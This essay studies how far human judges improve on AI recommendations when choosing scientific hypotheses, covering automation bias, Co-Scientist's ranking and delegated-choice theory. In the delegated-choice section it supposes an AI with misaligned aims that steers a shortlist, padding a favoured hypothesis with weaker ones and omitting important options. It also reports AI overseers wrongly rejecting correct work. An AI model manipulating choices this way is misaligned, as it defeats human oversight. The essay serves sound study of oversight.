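| Person | AI | 2.88 |
| Person | None | 2.26 |
| AI | Person | 2.27 |
| AI | AI | 1.68 |

When people gave the instructions, results did not differ statistically significantly between human and AI selectors. The AI selector also seems to have helped, since results were worse when nobody selected. But when the AI model gave the instructions, a human selector improved the results considerably.

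The laboratory's hypotheses come from an AI system, so its situation is more like the one in which the human selector helped. The comparison is loose, because the selectors could see the original picture and had only two versions to compare, while the head of the laboratory has 1,000 hypotheses and can't see the right answer. The AI selector in these comparisons was GPT-5, a model from 2025, and newer models may select better.

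### When to trust a judge's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and that the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast distant political events usually don't, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

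| Task | Do the cues predict the result? | Do people get prompt feedback? | Who picked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the closer of two pictures | Yes | Yes | No clear difference with human instructions; people with AI instructions |
| Choosing experiments to raise a known score | Yes | Yes, within hours | The best AI model |
| Predicting which research method will win | To some extent | Slowly, mostly on their own projects | An AI system trained on past results |
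| Choosing drug targets | Probably, but weakly | After months or years | Too few cases to say |
| Judging proposals that nobody has tried | Unclear | Rarely | Unknown without outcomes |

Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study did so badly. The trained AI system's success shows that the descriptions contained useful cues. But a researcher learns the results of only a few projects a year, and almost never learns how a rejected one would have turned out. Meehl's formulas, like the AI system, had an advantage over human judges because they were based on many recorded outcomes.

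A judge who works under these conditions can become skilled, but another judge may still be better. The experts in TasteVal worked on problems with clear scores and quick feedback, yet the best model was more efficient than they were. AI judges also need something to learn from. The untrained models that Wen and colleagues tested had read a great deal of research and could give plausible reasons for their choices, but they picked winners no better than chance. A well-argued recommendation from an AI judge is therefore no better evidence of accuracy than an expert's confidence.

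A hypothesis about antibiotic resistance probably falls between the third and fourth rows. Biology has regularities that a judge could learn, but the laboratory gets one result every few months, so its head has had little chance to learn which hypotheses succeed. An AI judge deserves no more trust than the head unless somebody has checked its picks against results in a similar field.

The laboratory can't do that check alone. Suppose one judge prefers the better of two hypotheses 65% of the time and another does so 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the laboratory would have to test both hypotheses in nearly 400 pairs. At 60 working days a test, this would take one bench about 180 years. Many laboratories could pool their results, including failures, or the judges could predict the results of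 finished experiments that neither has seen.

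## What a human decision-maker adds to an AI recommendation

The laboratory's head will usually see what the AI system recommends before judging hypotheses, rather than decide without AI or leave the whole decision to it. This could combine the strengths of the person and the AI, but the head might also overrule good recommendations and approve bad ones.

Suppose the head and the AI system separately judge the same 100 pairs of hypotheses. The head picks the better hypothesis in 60 pairs, and the AI system does in 75. If the head gets 70 right after seeing the AI system's recommendations, this is augmentation, because the head does better with AI than without it. Synergy would require a better result than either achieves alone, which here means more than 75.

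Augmentation doesn't show that the head contributed anything. A head who tossed a coin for each pair to decide whether to follow the AI system would get 67.5 right on average, which beats 60. Synergy is harder to achieve, but the head achieved it by choosing from an AI shortlist. That choice was worth more on average than either the AI system's favourite or the head's choice from a random 50.

### When overruling the AI helps

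With only two options, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. The final score is therefore 75, plus the mistakes the head corrects, minus those the head creates. The head improves on the AI system only if more than half of the overrides are right.

If their errors are independent, the head and the AI system will disagree on about 45 pairs. The AI system will be right in 30 of these and the head in 15, so a head who always insists on their own view gets only 60 pairs right. A head who overrules the AI system only 14 times and is right in 10 of them gets 81 right. To do this, the head needs some way to tell when to overrule it, such as a fact the AI system lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

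The same condition shows how good the head must be at spotting mistakes. If a is the AI system's accuracy, overrides help when

chance of overruling a wrong recommendation / chance of overruling a right one > a / (1 − a)

To improve on a system that is 75% accurate, the head must be more than 3 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. The ratio must be above 9 at 90% accuracy and above 99 at 99% accuracy. Suppose the head overrules 40% of wrong recommendations and 8% of right ones, a ratio of 5. The same rates would raise the score of a system with 75% accuracy to 79 but lower the score of a system with 90% accuracy to about 87.

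The condition changes if some mistakes do more harm than others. If a right override gains G and a wrong one loses L, overrides break even when a fraction L/(G + L) of them are right. Suppose the AI system rejects hypotheses at the screening stage and the head can rescue some of them. If rescuing a poor hypothesis wastes one careful reading, and rescuing a good one brings a net gain worth nine readings, the head breaks even by being right 10% of the time. The head needs to be right more often when overriding the final choice, because a wrong override there wastes the laboratory's only test.

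### What happens on average

The most comprehensive evidence on augmentation and synergy comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents find and read the studies, so the researchers can update the results as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. An effect size, written g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

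People with AI did better on average than people alone, an effect called augmentation (g = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come with a measure of how the AI did alone. In those, people with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, so there was no synergy (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

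Part of this shortfall may come from the method. Each experiment measures the person's score and the AI's score with some error, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high, just as the top score in a large pool of candidates does. This bias is small when one of the two is clearly better. Excluding 8 experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers also shrinks the shortfall to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

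Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same pattern in 2024, when they combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern doesn't depend on one generation of technology. The 2024 analysis also found that the result depended on who was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 when the person was better alone and lost 0.54 when the AI was better alone. This fits the break-even condition, since people who are better than the AI should more often be right when they overrule it.

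Several conditions went with better results in the 2026 analysis:

- People gained much more from AI when the AI alone was stronger than they were. The AI's lead was concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, as opposed to tasks where they created something.
- Both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different parts of a task. Because average synergy was negative, a higher figure need not mean that the combination beat the better of the two.
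- Augmentation was higher when the AI explained its output.
- People recruited through online crowdwork sites gained less than others.

These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers tested each condition separately, so a condition may look helpful only because it often occurs with another one. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

The averages also combine gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, and results varied so much between experiments that the average is of little use for predicting the effect in any one workplace. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it probably lags behind current AI systems. AI agents extracted the data, and the researchers spot-checked that work in what they describe as a sanity check.

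Vaccaro and colleagues show that adding a person to a strong AI system often makes its results worse. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a human decision-maker improves accuracy, but the findings don't show that the head should stop deciding. Goh and colleagues also observed worse results with a person involved, in a 2024 trial that Margondai and colleagues describe. Doctors had a median score of 74% for diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

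### Screening innovations with and without reasons

Most of these experiments did not involve choosing among new ideas. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied a task much closer to the laboratory's. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures and had received more submissions than its staff could easily screen. 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 health innovations should go on to the next stage.

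An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the set-up. The researchers drew the 48 innovations at random from 531 submissions. GPT-4 judged each one on five criteria and recommended passing 20 of the 48. Three of the criteria were fairly objective, such as whether a prototype existed, and two were more subjective, such as whether the submission was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

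Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each innovation. Seventy-two evaluators were connected with MIT Solve, but the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
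| Innovations that evaluators passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 recommended rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |

In the first column, evaluators could not see GPT-4's recommendations, so the figures show how often they would have agreed with GPT-4 anyway. Seeing a recommendation made a large difference, and adding a rationale increased the effect mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds. Evaluators without AI passed 76% of the innovations that GPT-4 rejected on those grounds. A recommendation alone lowered this by 20 percentage points, and a recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 32. For rejections on objective grounds, the rationale made no clear difference. The rationale therefore had the most influence where evaluators had the fewest facts to check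 it against. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way overall.

More agreement with GPT-4 could make decisions better or worse. The newest version of the study, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that recommendations improved decisions when given without rationales, but not with them. The rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. They also discouraged "productive overrides", where an evaluator correctly overrules a wrong recommendation. In the laboratory, finding one good hypothesis may justify reading many, so overruling recommendations to reject would need to be right only occasionally to be worthwhile.

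It is less certain that rationales cancel the benefit of AI than that they add nothing to it. In the 2025 version, evaluators did better with either kind of AI recommendation than without AI, and rationales were no better than bare recommendations. In the earliest version, which used ratings from MIT Solve's judges, the innovations that evaluators passed without AI scored 0.15 points higher on innovativeness than those they rejected. The gap was 0.37 with bare recommendations and 0.31 with rationales. On feasibility, the gap was slightly larger with rationales.

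All these comparisons judge decisions against expert opinion. In the newest version, a "wrong" rejection is one that an expert panel disagreed with, and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the panel had four members. Nobody yet knows which innovations will improve anyone's health. The researchers had also shown GPT-4 examples of MIT Solve's past decisions, so following its recommendations may have moved evaluators towards the organisation's preferences as well as towards better choices.

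The time limit may help to explain the result. Evaluators took about as long with rationales as without them, so any time they spent reading GPT-4's roughly 200-word reasons left less for the submission. A head who spends 20 minutes on each hypothesis would have more time to check the reasons. In the earlier version, evaluators who clicked around a submission more were more likely to overrule an explained rejection on objective grounds, although clicks are only a rough sign of careful reading.

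### Why explanations help in some studies

The finding that rationales added nothing seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which explanations were associated with larger gains. Two other experiments help explain how both could be right.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues asked 257 medical students in China to choose drugs for 15 patients described in exam questions. The students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and could then change their answers. The advice was right 73% of the time. In a test beforehand, the students answered 62% of similar questions correctly without advice.

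| Average probability that students gave the right drug | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| When the advice was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| All cases | 67.9% | 71.2% |

The explanations helped overall because GPT-4o was usually right. If their effects stayed the same, they would help whenever the advice was right more than about 44% of the time. But even with explanations, the students scored slightly below the roughly 73% they would have got by putting all their points on GPT-4o's first choice.

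The explanations did the most damage when a student's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, which is when the student's own judgement was most valuable. After seeing the advice, students in these cases gave the right drug an average probability of 36% without an explanation and 21% with one. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the model's fluency. GPT-4o explained its mistakes as persuasively as its correct answers, so the students could not use the quality of an explanation to judge whether the advice was right.

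Explaining an AI's predictions had no clear effect on people's accuracy in an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026). The researchers asked 320 people recruited online to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters of them also saw an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but they were no more accurate. A further analysis suggested that explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones.

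Only 86 of the 320 people (27%) got more answers right than GPT-4o did on the same cases. The others either matched it or did worse, so most people who made the final decision did not improve the accuracy of the predictions.

In all three experiments, explanations made people rely more on the AI. This should improve decisions if the AI is usually right when people disagree with it. Relying more on GPT-4o helped the medical students because it was more accurate than they were. More reliance should help little where people begin to follow wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, as they seem to have done in the study by Marusich and colleagues. Lane and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with the AI mainly on subjective rejections, and the panel disagreed with some of those.

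Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis also compared experiments with and without AI explanations, and found that people gained more over working alone when the AI explained itself. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, for instance by using a stronger AI. The meta-analysis reports the association only for augmentation, the gain over working alone, which people can increase by copying a stronger AI more closely. The three experiments are better evidence of what the explanation itself does, because they compare the same or very similar advice with and without one.

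The content of an explanation probably matters too. Marusich and colleagues used explanations based on facts that people could already see, so the explanations gave them little new information. In an experiment on lending decisions, reported in *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that explanations could improve accuracy when they complemented information that participants already held. Suppose the head of the laboratory knows that a published result behind hypothesis 412 failed to replicate. The head could tell whether the AI system relied on that result from an explanation that lists the evidence behind the recommendation, but not from a fluent paragraph about the hypothesis's promise. No experiment described here varies both the AI's accuracy and the content of its explanations, so this account remains a hypothesis.

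### Automation bias

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, which they have seen or could easily have found. If a system is right 95% of the time and the decision-maker has no other evidence, following its recommendation is reasonable, even though doing so will lead to a mistake in one case out of 20.

In a 2023 experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They could check each suggestion against the image, but their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and only 20% to 45% when they were wrong. More experienced radiologists were also misled, though less so.

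People also rely on AI too little. In another 2023 study of radiologists, AI predictions did not improve average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Telling people to trust AI less would therefore make them accept fewer bad recommendations but reject more good ones. To improve on the AI, people have to get better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones.

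Catching an AI's mistakes becomes harder as the AI improves, because the mistakes become rare. If each check takes 20 minutes, a reviewer who catches every mistake finds one about every 80 minutes when the system is wrong in one case out of four, and about every 33 hours when it is wrong in one case out of 100. In a 2022 field experiment, recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully and made worse decisions than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

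Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research finding that as AI becomes more reliable, an employer has to pay sharply more to keep people attentive to rare mistakes. The employer may then prefer to do without the better AI, or to use it without human review and accept an occasional failure. Skipping review may be sensible when mistakes do little harm, but an employer who keeps an inattentive reviewer pays for the review and still gets many of the failures.

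### Losing the skill to overrule

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which leaves people with the hardest parts. People then get less practice, although the remaining cases demand more skill. They also have to watch the automatic system for long periods, which people do poorly.

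An AI system might handle the ordinary hypotheses and send the laboratory head only the strange ones. But the head probably learned to recognise a strange hypothesis by reading many ordinary ones. Catalini and colleagues worry that automation will leave firms with too few new experts, but Bainbridge's irony applies even to existing experts.

The best-known recent evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Margondai and colleagues, followed experienced doctors at several centres that began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

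The study did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random, so other changes could explain part or all of the drop. It covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. It did not report how long the doctors spent examining each patient. The average number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill. The result is a reason to measure skill loss in other fields, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the drop.

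Evidence from older technologies is mixed. Research on pilots suggests that automation leaves their manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A head who oversees an AI system relies on skills more like the second kind. Reviews of dozens of classroom studies, however, found that pupils who used calculators became better at solving problems. But unlike AI judges, calculators do the arithmetic and leave the pupil to decide what to calculate.

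The head's loss of skill matters when the laboratory relies on the head to catch the AI system's mistakes. If the system chose hypotheses better than the head in every kind of case and never failed, the laboratory would lose little when the head got out of practice. Suppose the head starts out five times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one, and the system's accuracy is 75%. The head's overrides then improve the results, because the ratio only has to be above 3. If the system's accuracy later rises to 90% while the head's ratio slips to 4 through lack of practice, the overrides make the laboratory's choices worse, because the ratio would now have to be above 9.

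## Choosing from a list that the AI has written

Suppose the AI system writes 1,000 hypotheses, discards 995 and shows the other five to the head of the laboratory, who reads them carefully and picks one to test. The head could truthfully report that a human chose the experiment, but the AI system did most of the choosing.

### How much of the narrowing the person does

Counting bits gives a rough comparison of the two contributions. One bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so narrowing 1,000 candidates to one takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. The AI system's cut from 1,000 to 5 provides log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits. The head's choice among the five provides the other 2.3, less than a quarter of the total. With a shortlist of 50, the head would do 57% of the narrowing, and with a shortlist of about 32, the split would be even.

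Bits measure how many candidates someone removed, regardless of their value. A system that discarded 995 hypotheses at random would also supply 7.6 bits but add no value. If the AI system scores hypotheses with an accuracy of 0.5, keeping its top five raises their average value from 0 to about 1.4 standard deviations. A head who then divides the staff's 1,000 minutes of reading among those five adds about 1.0 more. The head supplies 23% of the bits but about 40% of the value, because a long reading is much more accurate than the AI system's score.

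The measure also doesn't account for how much the candidates differ. If the five hypotheses are versions of one idea, the head's 2.3 bits settle only the details. If 900 of the original 1,000 were obviously hopeless, 3.3 of the AI system's bits came from rejecting ideas that anybody would have rejected. The count also excludes the choices made before the 1,000 hypotheses existed, when the head ruled out most of biology by stating the research goal and the AI system chose which 1,000 ideas to write down.

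### How Co-Scientist makes its list

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a Google system that both writes and ranks hypotheses. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and the system turns it into criteria such as plausibility, novelty and testability. Agents that all run on Google's Gemini model then divide the work.

One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, some of them by simulating a debate among experts. A second agent criticises them. It first does a quick review, without searching the literature, and discards hypotheses that look flawed or unoriginal. It then gives the rest a full review against published papers. In a deeper check, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and examines each one separately.

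The ranking comes from a tournament. Every hypothesis starts with 1,200 points in the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. An agent decides which of two hypotheses is better, and the winner's rating rises while the loser's falls. Under the usual Elo formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. The agent judges leading hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns and gives weaker ones a single quick comparison.

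Another agent revises the top-ranked hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending them. Each revision enters the tournament alongside the original, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea without beating it. The system also summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the agents' instructions for the next round. At the end it writes an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses for the scientist. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system can explore thousands of directions and spends most of its computation on verification.

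Scientists can add their own hypotheses and reviews while the system runs, which gives them more influence than the final choice alone. In a search for leukaemia treatments, the system started from 2,300 approved drugs and oncologists saw the 30 it ranked highest. They picked five for testing, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells. The system narrowed the list by 6.3 bits and the oncologists by 2.6, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Three successes out of five is hard to interpret without knowing how many lower-ranked drugs would also have worked.

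The evidence that the rankings track quality is mixed. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the system on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. On open research problems, ratings rose the longer the system worked, but the system assigns those ratings itself, and according to the paper they may favour features unrelated to quality or accuracy. Experts also ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 problems, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but the average rank across four systems is always 2.5, so its lead was small.

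### Five explanations that all made sense

In the best-known test of such a ranked list, José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how certain genetic elements that carry antibiotic resistance genes reach many species of bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked his team's unpublished answer first of five. That answer was that the elements pick up tails from different viruses and use them to enter new hosts.

The team deliberately chose a solved problem, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) say this was because a new hypothesis can take decades to validate. The problem was also easier than it may sound, because the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team showed that these elements take virus tails to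 spread. At the time, though, the team thought the elements could only use tails from viruses infecting the same cell.

In the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, Penadés says of the other four explanations that "all of them made sense". One was new to the team, which began working on it. So even a leading specialist could not dismiss them just by reading them. Penadés recognised the right explanation because the team had already done the experiments.

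A scientist without those results would have had five plausible explanations and a ranking. If one of the five is right and each takes 60 days to test, finding it by testing them one at a time in random order takes 180 days on average. Following Co-Scientist's order would have taken 60 days, because it ranked the right one first. How much a scientist should rely on that order depends on how often the top explanation is right, which can't be estimated well from a single success.

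### Setting a rule before seeing the proposal

Co-Scientist's ranking may be inaccurate, but nothing in these cases suggests that the system was working toward a different goal from the scientists. Economists study a harder situation called delegated choice, in which the proposer has different aims from the person choosing.

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) describes a principal who lets an agent choose a project. The principal can verify the characteristics of the chosen project but can't see which others were available. The principal's main power is to decide in advance which kinds of project to permit. Here the head is the principal and the AI system is the agent.

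An earlier version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), uses an example from merger policy to explain why the principal should sometimes forbid good projects. Suppose a firm can propose merger A, which would earn it 10 and cost consumers 2, or merger B, which would earn it 6 and benefit consumers by 5. A regulator who cares about the total prefers B, by 11 to 8. But if the regulator permits every merger with a positive total, the firm proposes A. If the regulator permits only mergers that don't harm consumers, the firm has to propose B. However, if A is the only merger available, the regulator blocks it under the stricter rule and loses the total gain of 8.

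Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, calculated how much a principal can gain this way. They assume that the agent examines n independent candidates drawn from the same distribution, that none has negative value to the principal, and that the principal sees only the one proposed. They prove that, whatever the agent wants, the principal can use a simple threshold to get, on average, at least half of what they would get by choosing freely among all n.

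The proof is short if we ignore ties. Let θ be a value that the best of the n candidates exceeds half the time. The head promises to accept any proposal worth at least θ and to reject everything else.

- Half the time, at least one candidate qualifies. The system gains nothing from a rejected proposal, so it proposes one that qualifies, and the head gets at least θ. This is worth θ/2 on average.
- For any given candidate, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others qualifies. If the candidate itself then qualifies, the system has to propose it, and the head also gets whatever it is worth above θ. On average, the head therefore gets at least half of the amount by which the best candidate exceeds θ.

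Together these come to at least half the average value of the best candidate. This guarantee covers the worst possible case, and the laboratory could do better. Suppose the head accepts only hypotheses worth at least 2.5. On average, about six of the 1,000 qualify, and the chance that none does is 0.2%. The head then gets at least 2.5 on average, even if the system always proposes the worst hypothesis that qualifies. A perfect judge who saw all 1,000 would get 3.24 on average. Without a rule, a system whose aims were unrelated to the head's would propose what amounts to a random hypothesis, worth 0 on average.

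To set the threshold, the head needs to know roughly how many hypotheses the system considered. If it considered only 10, there is a 6% chance that any of them is worth 2.5 or more, so a threshold of 2.5 will usually leave the head with nothing.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, in their model, demanding a list of five is no safer than demanding a single proposal. For any selection scheme, some rule for accepting or rejecting a single proposal gives the same outcome. A system that knows how the head chooses can get hypothesis 412 chosen by listing it with four others that the head will like less. A list is useful when the system shares the head's aims but judges poorly, because the head can then correct the system's mistakes.

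### When the head can't tell what a proposal is worth

These guarantees require the head to know the value of whatever the system proposes. Armstrong and Vickers note in the 2008 version that the outcome may still be uncertain, as long as both sides have the same information about the project. The head therefore needs to know hypothesis 412's chances of surviving its test as well as the AI system does, but not whether it will survive.

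This assumption fails when people have too much to assess, and it may still fail when the list is short. A 2025 feature in Nature reports that Co-Scientist's summary reports can be tens or hundreds of pages long. At two minutes a page, five reports of 100 pages each would use up the staff's 1,000 minutes. Skimming is risky because, as a leader of the project told Google DeepMind, one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output.

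Suppose the head accepts only hypotheses that score as highly as the top 0.6% of the pool, and the system's aims are unrelated to the hypotheses' value and to the head's mistakes. An accepted hypothesis is then worth 2.8 on average if the head judges perfectly, about 2.3 if the head reads for 20 minutes, and about 0.9 if the head reads for one minute. The result could be much worse if the system can predict which poor hypotheses the head will overrate, or can write poor hypotheses in a way that makes the head overrate them.

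Two papers study what remains of the guarantee in such cases. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), no rule secures a fixed share of the ideal if the principal's rule can't depend on a proposal's actual value. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the agent can lie about a proposal's value and the principal can pay to inspect it. If the agent's advice is free, the principal can secure a third of what the best possible scheme would give by either inspecting a single proposal or searching without the agent, whichever has the higher expected value. This guarantee is weaker than Kleinberg and Kleinberg's half, because even the best possible scheme may fall far short of the ideal.

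Competition between proposers can lead to a better choice. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe models in which each agent benefits only if the principal picks its proposal. When the agents have similar sets of candidates to draw on, the principal's result approaches the ideal as the number of agents grows. Several copies of one AI system might not compete like this, since they could all have the goal of getting the same hypothesis chosen.

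This theory is relevant to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A final human choice leads to a good result only if the list contains good options and the person can recognise them, so it may not protect against a system with the wrong aims.

Suppose training has rewarded the laboratory's system for hypotheses that survive their tests, so it favours safe and trivial ones. The head may judge all five listed hypotheses correctly and still be unable to pick the important one that the system left out. The head can reject all five, but the same system will write the next list. If the important hypothesis is on the list but the head can't tell it from the others, the head will pick it only one time in five. The head can still veto a visibly dangerous experiment.

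### Help with judging

Scalable oversight is meant to deal with the problem of recognition by helping people judge AI work they couldn't assess unaided, often by using other AI systems. Two of its main ideas date from 2018, when Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems and Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed breaking hard questions into easier ones. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues studied AI systems that criticise their own answers.

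An AI critic might point out that hypothesis 412 contradicts a known result, so the head of the laboratory could check that result instead of reading everything. In a debate, one system would argue for hypothesis 412 and another for hypothesis 87, each with a reason to expose the other's errors. Decomposition would split hypothesis 412 into claims small enough for the head to check one at a time.

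All these methods are meant to replace a judgement the head can't make with smaller ones the head can make. They work only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones and someone can combine the small judgements correctly. They add nothing to the list unless one of the systems is allowed to argue for a hypothesis that the screen rejected.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple aids on people who knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, so a person who expects the AI to be right may favour its arguments.

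In the first study, 192 people answered hard questions with two possible answers. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on these questions 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. When a model is usually right, a small drop in accuracy on the questions it gets right can cancel a larger gain on the questions it gets wrong.

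In the second study, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and one group also received the model's guidance on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when they were wrong. A head who spends an hour checking a hypothesis may therefore feel surer of it without judging it any better.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with an AI model did better than people or the model alone. They found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The overall gain may have come largely from people answering the questions they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. If so, the gain will shrink as models become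 able to answer more of the questions that people can.

These results are stronger evidence against the simplest aids than against scalable oversight in general, because the participants were not specialists and neither study tested a full debate between two systems. But the results suggest comparing any aid with simply accepting the AI's answer, since people can find an aid helpful even when it works no better than that.

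### AI overseers that reject correct work

If people can't check everything, another AI system can check it for them, but it may believe whatever the first system says about how carefully it worked. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* and found a different problem.

Chen and colleagues gave five AI models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion. When it broke one, the customer reviews shown to the overseer always included the one that revealed the error. Chen and colleagues varied whether a label showed which restaurant each review described. They also varied the assistant's account of its own work, called a trace, from nothing to a detailed list of checks with a special assurance about one criterion. That assurance was false when the recommendation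 was wrong.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however elaborate the trace was. But longer traces made some of them reject more correct recommendations. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, overseers rejected an average of 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with the most elaborate one. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

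In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer said it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint and cut Qwen3-Next's wrongful rejection rate under the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, longer traces led the three more suspicious models to reject more correct work. Qwen3-Next's confidence was almost no use for spotting its wrongful rejections, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

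For 1,000 unlabelled cases, half of them correct, adding a detailed trace would prevent about 7 missed errors and cause about 105 more wrongful rejections. The extra suspicion is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. In the laboratory, a wrongful rejection could be the more harmful mistake, because it might discard the only important hypothesis on the list. If the overseer instead sends rejected work to the head for a second look, the head is soon overloaded again.

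The study can't rule out gullibility in general. The errors in its tasks were simple and the evidence against them was always visible, whereas the evidence against a hypothesis may be in a paper the overseer doesn't have. The study also didn't test people on the same tasks. In the study by Lane and colleagues, human evaluators were more likely to follow an AI recommendation when it came with reasons, while some of these AI overseers were more likely to reject one. The laboratory could check whether an overseer is too ready to accept or reject hypotheses by giving it some that have already passed their tests and some that have failed, with and without traces, and counting each kind of mistake.

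## Arguments for human judgement in science

Even if tests showed that an AI system picked hypotheses more accurately than the laboratory's head, there could still be reasons to keep people involved. Accepting a hypothesis means weighing harms, and science should produce understanding as well as results. Experimenters also know things they have never written down, and science may need more variety than one AI system provides. Each of these arguments has some true premises, but most of them support something weaker than giving people the final choice.

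### Deciding how much evidence is enough

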